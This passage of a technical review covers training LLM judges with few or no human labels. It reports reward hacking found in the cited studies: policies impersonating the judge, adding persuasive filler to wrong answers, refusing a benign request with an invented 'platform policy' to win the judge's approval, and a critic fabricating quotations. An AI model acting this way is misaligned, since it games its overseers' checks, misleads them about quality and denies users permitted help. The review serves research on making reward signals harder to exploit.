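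where α sets the weight of predictability. Suppose that the model has to label four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. The two claims in each pair can't both be true. Calling honesty and correct code more harmless also makes each label easy to predict from the other, because both fit one idea of harmlessness. ICM begins with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps changes that raise the score.

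The experiments used Llama models that had only been pretrained to predict text, so their skill at judging is unlikely to have come from earlier preference training. On pairs from the Alpaca dataset, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on ICM's labels reached 68.0% accuracy, against 65.5% with human labels and 65.2% with GPT-4o's. Repeated runs varied by less than a point, but the test set had only 933 pairs, so the lead is close to the margin of error. Also, each human training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four people.

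*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied ICM to moral judgments. A reward model trained on 4,000 ICM labels, and then on its own pseudo-labels, was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate, close to one trained with human labels.

Wen and colleagues also designed a test that ICM should fail. In each pair of poems, the correct choice was the one that mentioned the sun, but they told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. The model didn't already judge poems by whether they mentioned the sun, so it could have learned this preference only from a label or an instruction.

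### How the loop goes wrong

Voting can't expose an error that the judge makes consistently. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often such errors occur in financial question answering. The models gave 60% of their wrong answers with at least 80% consistency, and some errors were perfectly consistent. A filter that keeps only consistent verdicts would face the same problem, although the experiment did not involve judging pairs.

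Adding more votes doesn't remove these errors, as the uneven judge showed. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them population-majority bias, to distinguish them from chance errors in small samples.

Using several different judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. At that correlation, averaging all ten reduces random error about as much as averaging three and a half independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the shared mistakes, so some annotation is still needed.

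Training on mistaken votes also strengthens the mistakes, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call confirmation bias in *Beyond Majority Voting*. Liang and colleagues attribute TTRL's small gains to growing bias in the pseudo-labels. In their Qwen3-8B experiment, plain voting lowered the RMB score by 4.6 points to 74.2%, and ConsistRM without its memory fell to the same score. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* offers a way to detect the problem by comparing the average reward from voting with the average reward from true labels. If only the voting reward keeps rising, the model's answers are becoming more consistent but not more accurate. The check needs true labels for at least a sample of the data.

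Wrong labels don't always do harm. When Liang and colleagues removed the pseudo-labels that conflicted with human ones and retrained the judge, its average changed from 73.5% to 73.3%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) proposes that, in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors in a batch push the model in the same direction. Unrelated errors, such as misreading a date in one pair and a formula in another, may largely cancel, but if a judge consistently favours long responses, training on its votes would strengthen that bias.

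*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how label-free methods respond to such distractions. In one task, a model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options. The researchers chose one of the two at random and changed its punctuation or tense, or added a character who agreed with it. Accuracy fell most for the distractions that were most salient to the model. In another task, most methods sorted political statements by their leaning even when the prompt asked about their factual accuracy. None of the methods was reliable across all the tests. The methods used prompts and simple classifiers on the model's internal state, without written reasoning, so a judge that reasons in writing might do better.

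A judge can become more consistent without becoming much more accurate. Either change can raise its score when both response orders are scored together, as in JudgeBench. ConsistRM shows some of this effect with Qwen3-4B, whose ordinary RewardBench score rose by 1.7 points, from 78.6% to 80.3%. When Liang and colleagues required the right verdict in both orders, its score rose by 4.5 points, from 69.7% to 74.2%. A verdict that doesn't depend on order is valuable in practice, but most of the 4.5-point gain is weak evidence that the judge has learned what people prefer.

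### Shifts without a test

Researchers have tested label-free judges on several benchmarks with new prompts and new response writers. Liang and colleagues also tested a shift to code, where ConsistRM beat training with human labels by 4.5 points with Qwen3-4B and by 2.4 points with Qwen3-8B. However, HelpSteer3 includes code pairs, so code may not have been new to either judge.

Researchers have studied changes in people's preferences much less. None of these studies compares a judge's accuracy across separate groups of labellers, as Ouyang and colleagues did for scalar models. PPE's votes come from people in many countries, but an average over all of them can't show whether self-training helps some groups and hurts others. The label-free method failed in the poem experiment, the only one here with a preference that the starting model couldn't have guessed.

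The benchmarks also use fixed responses. Training a policy on the judge's verdicts changes its responses, and may shift them toward ones that exploit the judge's most consistent error.

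## Using the judge to train another model

Training a policy on a judge's verdicts is a harder test of transfer than a static benchmark, because during training the policy's responses drift away from the judge's training data and towards whatever the judge rewards, including responses it rewards by mistake.

### How a small flaw in the judge grows

Suppose a judge overrates stories that end with a moral, and 2% of the policy's stories do. In random pairs of its stories, about 4% contain exactly one with a moral. Even if the judge gets half of those pairs wrong, the flaw lowers its accuracy by only two points, and a benchmark might not reveal it. But stories with a moral win more often than they should, so the policy writes more of them. Once half its stories end with a moral, half the pairs contain exactly one, and the flaw causes errors on a quarter of all pairs. When nearly every story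 has a moral, few pairs contain exactly one, so the judge's accuracy on the current pairs recovers even though the stories have become worse.

Two judges with the same error rate can also push a policy in different directions. Raychev and colleagues show why for DPO. Let Δ be the policy's log-probability margin for the better response over the worse one, measured relative to the reference model. A correct verdict gives the loss −log σ(βΔ) and a wrong verdict gives −log σ(−βΔ). The gradients of the two losses differ by

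$$\nabla\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla\ell_{\text{right}}=\beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

and ∇Δ has a different size and direction for each pair. As with wrong pseudo-labels, unrelated errors partly cancel, while errors that all favour morals add up. Static accuracy counts both kinds alike.

To find out whether the policy has really improved, researchers need a measure other than the judge that trained it. In mathematics, they can check its answers against known ones. Stories have no known answers, so researchers usually rely on a larger judge, and their results then depend on that judge.

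### More accurate judges, lower-rated stories

Raychev and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 GenRM study, trained policies to write stories. They measured quality with the 32-billion-parameter judge described earlier, which was trained on Reddit votes and which they call Gold. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on Gold's labels, using supervised fine-tuning for answer-only judges and GRPO for reasoning judges.

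They chose GRPO because it raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with Gold from 60% to 83%, while STaR barely changed it. STaR's failure is unsurprising for a judge this weak, because at 60% accuracy, the simple model of lucky guesses from the GenRM discussion implies that two thirds of the rationales STaR kept were guesses.

Reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often than answer-only judges at every size. Each judge then trained a policy by online DPO, in which the training pairs come from the current policy. For every prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge compared them in both orders, and the trainer dropped the pair if the two verdicts conflicted. Training ran for about 460 steps. Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and Gold's comparisons of these stories gave each snapshot of the policy an Elo rating.

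The table shows how much higher the policy's best rating was with the answer-only judge than with the reasoning judge. The last column converts the gap into the share of comparisons that the answer-only judge's policy should win.

| Policy size | Judge size | Gap in peak Elo | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
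| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

Policies trained with answer-only judges were rated higher in seven of eight settings, and in five of those seven the interval for the difference in ratings excludes zero. They were also rated higher in the same seven settings when ratings were averaged over each policy's five best snapshots.

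Static accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training the judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during GRPO and used each version to train a policy. The version that agreed with Gold 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. They used fewer prompts for this comparison than for the main experiment and report no repeated runs, so it shows that a judge with higher static accuracy can train a worse policy, but not how often this happens.

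The policies trained by reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 Elo compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the reasoning judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while Gold's rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the smaller policies peaked near the end of training, but the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the experiment doesn't show that this explains the early peak.

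Making the judge larger generally helped, even when it was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing the 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with the 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak from 1,488 to 1,719. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

### How much depends on Gold

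The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so the experiment doesn't show that writing a rationale makes a judge worse at training policies. Raychev and colleagues present the comparison as one between practical pipelines. An extra result suggests that training matters. With 4-billion-parameter judges that had received no preference training in the experiment, the reasoning judge's policy peaked higher, at 542 against 476. After training, the answer-only judge's policy peaked higher, at 961 against 803.

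The eight settings are also not fully independent. Four of them use the same pair of 4-billion-parameter judges, so a quirk in one of those judges would affect half the table. Each policy comes from a single training run, and the intervals cover only the variation in Gold's recorded comparisons, so the result of another run might fall outside them.

Gold is itself an answer-only Qwen3 judge, trained by supervised fine-tuning like the smaller answer-only judges. The reasoning judges still agreed with Gold more often on stories written by people, but the resemblance might help the answer-only judges on the policy's stories. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned judge may revert to the preferences of the model it started from when it judges unfamiliar text, and that Gold and the answer-only judges may share those preferences. They have not tested this. They also measured Gold's agreement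 with Reddit votes only on human stories, so nobody knows how well Gold matches readers' preferences on stories that a policy has optimised for a judge.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with the answer-only judge began with the same line. Anyone who read several would notice the repetition, but Gold compared two stories at a time and still rated them highly.

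Raychev and colleagues also had another judge, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the best policies in two settings. It chose the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The 95% interval for the combined result, 42 of 80, is 41.7% to 63.1%, so these comparisons can't establish which design is better.

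It does give some indication of the size of the advantage, because Gold's ratings imply win rates of 69% and 82% in these settings, or about 60 wins out of 80, which is well outside the interval. Noise could explain part of the shortfall, since the second judge compared each pair only once and in one order. Even so, a judge from the same model family did not reproduce Gold's large margins.

### A reasoning reference gives the opposite result

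Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment on general instructions and found that reasoning judges did better than non-reasoning ones. Their reference model, gpt-oss-120b, is larger than the judges and reasons before it answers. They used it to score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, then trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores. They trained the reasoning judges first to imitate the reference model's rationales and then with GRPO. Finally, they used each judge to train policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

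The table compares each judge's agreement with the reference, on a scale where 100 is perfect, and what happened to the policies it trained.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Answer-only, 14B, with the reference's criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Kept rising |
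| Reasoning, 8B, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 4B, GRPO only | 85.1 | Stayed well below those with imitation |
| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO only | 86.0 | Stayed well below those with imitation |

A judge's static agreement with the reference again failed to predict how well the policies it trained would score. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference less often than the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge, but it trained better-scoring policies.

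The reasoning judges trained with GRPO alone most resemble those of Raychev and colleagues, and they also did badly here. Policies trained with them scored high with the judge but not with the reference, much like policies trained with answer-only judges. The advantage of the other reasoning judges therefore seems to come from imitating the reference's reasoning rather than from simply writing a rationale. Reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without improving its responses, was also worse with judges that imitated rationales of about 43 tokens than with judges that imitated rationales of about 200 tokens.

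The reference also gave high scores to bad responses. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused and cited a "platform policy". It then wrote a fake end-of-response line, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the reference's instructions several times to counter it, without success.

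The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge that compares responses in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. On the creative-writing part, this policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses used similar tricks and scored 90.8%.

In both experiments, the judges trained most like the reference produced the policies that the reference rated highest. Gold learned to give verdicts directly, and so did the judges whose policies it rated highest. The judges whose policies gpt-oss-120b rated highest had copied its reasoning. This pattern would explain the experiments' opposite results without assuming that either kind of judge is generally better, but two experiments can't establish it as a rule. Neither experiment had people rate the policies' responses.

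Hong and colleagues also claim a better final policy with their long-reasoning judge than with a scalar reward model, but they also changed how they trained the policy, so the improvement could come from the training procedure as well as from the judge. The scalar model gave each response a reward, while the judge compared responses in pairs and its preferences were used directly to update the policy. When the judge gave only a winner, they gave less weight to preferences with longer rationales, assuming that these indicated a closer contest.

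### Judges tend to favour their own model family

A reference from the same family as the judge or policy raises a further problem, because language models often prefer text from related models. This preference is hard to measure. If a Qwen judge often picks responses by Qwen models, those responses may simply be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises this objection to measures based on raw scores.

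In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by holding the responses fixed and changing the judge. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared responses from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own output. Gemma's responses got 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% on average from the other three, a difference of 8.4 points. The difference was positive for all four families, averaging 6.7 points, and was smallest for Llama, at 3.4. The effect was essentially unchanged after controlling for human annotators' verdicts on a subset of the pairs.

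The corrected bias is 7.6 points for both the Qwen judge and the Yi judge. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for the others would have been misleading. That comparison gives the Qwen judge a bias of 16 points, mostly because Qwen's responses were the strongest, and the Yi judge almost none.

Judges may favor text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. They assigned it roughly twice the probability per token. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this predictability, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. They treat this result as descriptive, not as proof that predictability causes the preference.

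Other measurements are more mixed. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges tended to score their own families' responses higher after controlling for quality, but Llama 3 8B scored its own responses lower than their quality warranted. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a preference of 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama, but −2.8 for Qwen. Its task is closer to story judging than general chat is, so we can't assume that Gold favours Qwen's stories.

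Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models throughout, including for the second judge, Gold. A judge's preference for its own model family wouldn't by itself favour either policy, since both come from the same model. The greater danger is that the judges share blind spots, so a story that misleads a small Qwen3 judge may mislead Gold too.

### When the policy judges itself

Math problems let researchers see such errors directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used one model as both policy and judge. Qwen3-4B-Base solved grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, then judged each of its solutions by answering "Is the answer correct?" The reward was its log-probability for "Yes", so training used no reference answers.

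Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with rewards based on the true answers. Some of that rise may have come from better formatting, since an answer counted only if it appeared in a LaTeX box. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond this point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer, or included the statement that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

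Averaging the rewards from four different models made the curve smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy found patterns that most of the models rewarded.

Giving the judge correct answers worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so 1% of one pass through them is about 75 answers.

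The form of the reward may help explain why so few were enough. Suppose a persuasive phrase raises the probability of "Yes" for a wrong solution from 0.90 to 0.99. The reward is the logarithm of this probability, so it rises by only 0.10. If the judge is given the right answer and assigns the same solution a probability of 0.001, the reward is −6.9. Averaged over 100 problems, that one penalty is 0.07 per problem, nearly as much as the phrase gains on each of the others. With a reward of 0 or 1, the penalty could be at most 1, so 1% might not be enough.

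*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used DPO to train Qwen3 policies on their own verdicts about GSM8K answers, which had to be in a short format that left little room for reasoning. Two rounds of training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than before. When an answer needed approval from Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges together, 55% of the wrong answers still passed.

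The possible damage depends on how often the policy is right. If *a* is its accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects, the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}-a\,\mathrm{FNR}\;\le\;1-a$$

At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 73.5. When the policy could reason in full, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was 8.6 points. But a policy's accuracy can fall during training, as it did for Rentschler and Roberts, and the maximum gap then grows.

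Zhou also found a remedy for problems with a definite answer. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. Training with this stricter judge kept false acceptances at zero. S2J, a judge trained to solve a problem before comparing responses, uses a similar idea. The remedy doesn't carry over directly to judging short stories, because there is no single answer for the judge to commit to.

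### When static accuracy is informative

Static accuracy did predict how far training eroded a judge's ability to reject wrong answers in Wang (2026), *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. Wang trained two small policies on GSM8K against frozen judges that had received no training for the task. The table shows each judge's initial accuracy and the erosion by steps 101 to 150 for a policy with half a billion parameters. Accuracy is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

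| Judge | Accuracy before training | Loss of ability to reject wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 37% |

Across all twelve combinations of policy and judge, more accurate judges tended to be fooled less (rank correlation −0.69). The combinations share judges and policies, so they provide weaker evidence than twelve independent results would. Judges of similar size from different model families also differed widely in how much they were fooled.

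This is consistent with the story-writing results. Wang compared untrained judges with the same prompt, whereas Raychev and colleagues found that the static ranking failed when judges differed in training method or training time. A developer might reasonably use static accuracy to reject a weak judge, but not to choose between two strong ones trained in different ways.

Even the best judge helped the policies only a little. No combination of judge and policy raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than four points at any stage. Rewards based on true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but made no detectable difference to the smaller one's, so the judges alone can't explain why the smaller policy improved so little. Both policies had already been trained on worked GSM8K solutions, which may be why they lacked the rapid early gain that Rentschler and Roberts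 saw in a model without such training.

The accuracy of sampled solutions did rise, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang's checks suggest that most of this rise was sharpening, as described in the theory of self-training. The policies' random samples became more like their single most likely answers, but those answers hardly improved. A developer who looked only at samples from training could mistake the rise for new ability.

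### Training a critic to help the judge

A developer can also make a judge harder to fool by training a critic to point out errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. The policy, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a solution, then acted as the critic and argued against it. A smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. These votes set the rewards, without using the true answers. For example, if six votes favoured the solution, its writer got a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

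| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the policy learned to impersonate the judge in its solutions, and by 60% of the way through training it almost always did so. The judge became less able to separate right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy fell. With a critic, both stayed stable for much longer. A developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability matters more than the two extra points.

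They also had the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, without a critic. The policy exploited this judge faster than the single-solution judge, because the comparisons depended on things other than correctness. Most generative preference models also compare pairs, so they may be open to the same exploitation, although the judge here had no preference training.

In early trials of debate, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Penalties for exceeding a limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the policy reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level the stronger judge had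 reached with one round of criticism. Kenton and colleagues caution that it may be much harder for a judge to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones where no answer is objectively correct, as with most of the preferences these judges learn.

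## Where human judgement still enters when annotation is removed

Training a judge "without human annotation" usually removes only one kind of human input, new preference labels. People still wrote many of the prompts, decided what makes one response worse than another, and in most cases gave the feedback used to train the base model. The table lists these inputs for the main methods.

| Method | Preference labels | Prompts | Rules people wrote | Instruction-tuned base | Another AI's part | Labelled tests consulted |
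|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-DPO judge (GenRM) | 61,000 | Existing dataset | Instructions for judging | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4 gave the labels | RewardBench |
| GRAM-R² | 40,500 with explanations, a million without | Existing datasets, Stack Exchange | Instructions for judging | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3-14B wrote rationales | Scores for three amounts of pseudo-labels |
| S2J | 20,000 | Existing datasets | Solve first, then judge | Qwen2.5 | A scalar reward model scored open-ended answers | Scores for each training mix |
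| EvalPlanner | None; answers to mathematics problems | Chat and mathematics | An answer to an altered instruction is worse | Llama 3.1 | A model wrote the responses | Scores for each round |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | None | Real users' requests | An answer to an altered instruction is worse | Llama 3 | Mixtral wrote the responses | Scores for each round |
| Judge of images and text | None | Existing prompts | Altered details make a response worse | Llama 3.2 | None | Two benchmarks, used to decide when to stop |
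| ConsistRM | Used only to discard easy pairs | HelpSteer3 | Typical rationales earn a bonus | Qwen3 and others | 17 models wrote the responses | Scores for each variant |
| ICM | None | Existing pairs | Labels must not contradict one another | None, pretrained only | None for the labels | A labelled test set |

Labelled tests can still influence a method that trains without labels, for example if researchers use the test scores to choose which training round to keep. When a paper reports a score for every round, readers often can't tell whether the scores were used this way.

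### What "label-free" leaves out

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, call a reward label-free if training uses no human-provided correct answers. This includes rewards from the model itself, such as its confidence, agreement among its answers, or agreement across rewordings of a prompt. It also includes rewards from a stronger language model that judges every response. Because the definition applies only to the current training run, these rewards count as label-free even if people spent years correcting the stronger model.

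A count of labels can also leave out most of the human work behind them. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 labelled pairs, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected three to five independent judgements for each, a total of about 121,000 to 202,000. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering, and those who judged science needed a relevant degree.

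Written rules can replace labels only to the extent that they capture what people want. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined policies trained on medical and science tasks, where a language model checked each response against a list of criteria. Even with a strong checker, the responses became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and evaluators who judged them without the list found that their overall quality had fallen. A criterion such as "mentions side effects" rewards a response for mentioning them, but adding a false sentence lowers the score only if someone wrote a criterion against it. The evaluators were also language models, calibrated against experts, so they may miss some of the same errors as the checkers.

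### What large developers use

Training reports for large released models show which of these inputs companies still pay for.

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from Moonshot AI, describes a model that judges its own responses to creative and open-ended prompts. Moonshot first trained it as a critic on a mix of public and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, the critic compares pairs of responses against three kinds of written criteria: the company's core values, rules against reward hacking, and criteria that its data team wrote for particular instructions. Moonshot also keeps updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, and claims that this improves the critic's judgement on subjective tasks.

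That is a strong claim about transfer, and it calls for caution because training on mathematics alone made S2J's judge agree less often with user votes. Kimi K2's critic may behave differently because it is much larger and also had preference data, but Moonshot's account of the critic includes no measurement of this effect.

In *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot extended the approach to models that write code, search the web and produce documents. Automatic checks test correctness, and generative judges score qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. The judges follow "Kimi's internal value criteria", and Moonshot uses several sets of criteria to make any one harder to exploit. The description of these judges covers their criteria but not their training data.

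NVIDIA gives more detail. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a judge, using HelpSteer3, votes from Chatbot Arena and synthetic safety data. The judge reasons about two responses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its reward in GRPO is

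$$R=-10\,I_{\text{format}}-|P_1-G_1|-|P_2-G_2|-|P_r-G_r|$$

Here *P* is the judge's prediction, *G* is the value from the label, and *I*_format is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two responses have labelled scores of 4 and 2, and the pair has a labelled rank of 2. A judge that predicts scores of 4 and 3 and a rank of 3 picks the right winner but understates the margin, so its reward is −2 instead of 0. A reward based only on the verdict would not penalize this error.

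NVIDIA then used the judge to train the policy, which wrote 16 responses to each prompt. These form 120 possible pairs. NVIDIA instead arranged the responses in a circle and had the judge compare each with the next in both orders, which takes 32 judgements.

NVIDIA kept collecting preference data after it had a working generative judge. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it trained a judge that also follows written principles, which let the company steer the policy on topics such as safety and the model's own identity. It used this judge throughout reinforcement learning and again in a final stage. The training data included HelpSteer3, Chatbot Arena votes and newly collected human preferences. NVIDIA built another judge for the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it later trained a version of that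 judge with a penalty for long reasoning, so that running it would take less compute. The training data for that project again included newly collected preference data.

### What adoption can show

*Nemotron 3 Nano* justifies using a generative judge by citing earlier studies in which such judges generalised better than Bradley-Terry models. One of the works it cites, HelpSteer3-Preference, used different base models for its generative and scalar models. NVIDIA reports that its own judge improved on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test as training went on, but doesn't report a comparison with a scalar model trained on the same labels. The accounts of the judges in *Nemotron 3 Super*, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* and the two Kimi reports don't include that comparison either, and none of them varies the number of human labels.

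Two companies have run large reasoning judges at scale and released capable models, which shows that such judges are practical. Adoption can't show that a scalar model would have produced a worse policy or needed more labels. A company may also prefer a generative judge for other reasons, such as being able to change a written principle without collecting new data. Companies have little reason to publish the judges they gave up on, so the published cases probably look better than the average attempt.

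*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a 26-billion-parameter reasoning judge to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended prompts in Indian languages. The developers left the result out of the released model. After training with the judge, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5% when the target language was English, and the policy often copied the Indian-language source text instead. The length of the policy's reasoning also drifted, because the judge was given only final answers. NVIDIA had the same problem with reasoning length in Nemotron 3 Nano and added a length control.

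The developers checked the judge only against labels from other models, and they acknowledge that they never validated it against the preferences of Indian-language speakers. High agreement with those labels could reflect preferences that the models share with one another but not with these speakers.

### Choosing which labels to buy

A developer can collect a few labels where they help most instead of removing labels entirely. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for models that solve mathematics and logic problems. All the tasks had checkable answers, so each collected label was the correct answer. For the unlabelled problems, the majority answer among the model's samples served as a pseudo-label, as in TTRL.

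They value a label by how much it would change the training update. If *A* holds the GRPO advantages computed with the true answer and *Ã* those computed with the majority answer, the corrective advantage gap is

$$s=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$$

Suppose five of eight solutions give the same wrong answer. If the other three are correct, scoring against the true answer reverses every advantage, and the gap is 5.66. If only one is correct, the gap is 4.88. If none is correct, the gap is 2.83, because scoring against the true answer gives all eight the same reward and only cancels the bad update. The gap is zero when the majority answer is correct.

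The gap can't be computed before obtaining the correct answer, so the CARE method predicts it with two small classifiers. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the model's internal state and the spread and length of its answers. Problems whose majority answers seem most reliable keep those answers as pseudo-labels, at reduced weight. For the rest, the second classifier predicts the gap. CARE obtains correct answers for the problems with the largest predicted gaps and drops the others.

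The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. All the methods that buy answers had a 20% budget.

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% of true answers | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% with the largest actual gaps | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
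| All true answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Providing true answers for a random fifth of the problems worked no better than providing none. CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority votes and full labelling.

Some of CARE's advantage comes from dropping bad pseudo-labels rather than from choosing good labels. CARE beat even the method that knew the actual gaps but kept training on every pseudo-label it hadn't replaced. The other selection methods also did better when Wang, Lu and colleagues trained only on the purchased answers.

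With the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling using 40% of the answers. That 40% is counted over two passes through the data, so it could cover up to 80% of the distinct problems. The researchers also aimed to maximise accuracy at the best checkpoint, which a developer can find only with a labelled test.

CARE would need changes before it could choose which preference pairs to label. A judge has only two possible verdicts, so when its votes are split and the majority is wrong, replacing the majority label with the true one reverses every advantage. The gap between the two sets of advantages is the same for all such pairs, so CARE's second classifier can't rank them. If the judge gives the same wrong verdict every time, the gap is zero, because all the samples get equal rewards under either label. CARE would then have no reason to request a label for that pair, even though voting can't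 reveal the error.

Preference labels are also less reliable than answers to mathematics problems. With labellers as noisy as those of Ouyang and colleagues, about one purchased label in six would be wrong. The majority of three independent labellers would be right 93% of the time, at three times the price. The judge's votes may also be split on the same pairs that people disagree about. If so, a developer who buys labels for those pairs would get the noisiest ones.

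### Whether a judge that transfers well still needs people

A developer can do without most labels when the base model already represents the relevant preference. Judges trained on labels from ICM and ConsistRM, for example, performed about as well as judges trained on human labels.

The developer still has to find out which preferences the model represents. In the poem experiment, ICM labelled pairs at chance level, which was clear only from comparing its labels with the true ones. Checking takes far fewer labels than training. For a judge that is 80% accurate, about 250 independent labels are enough to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points, and about 680 to within three. In favourable cases, annotation could shrink from tens of thousands of training labels to a few hundred test labels for each kind of prompt.

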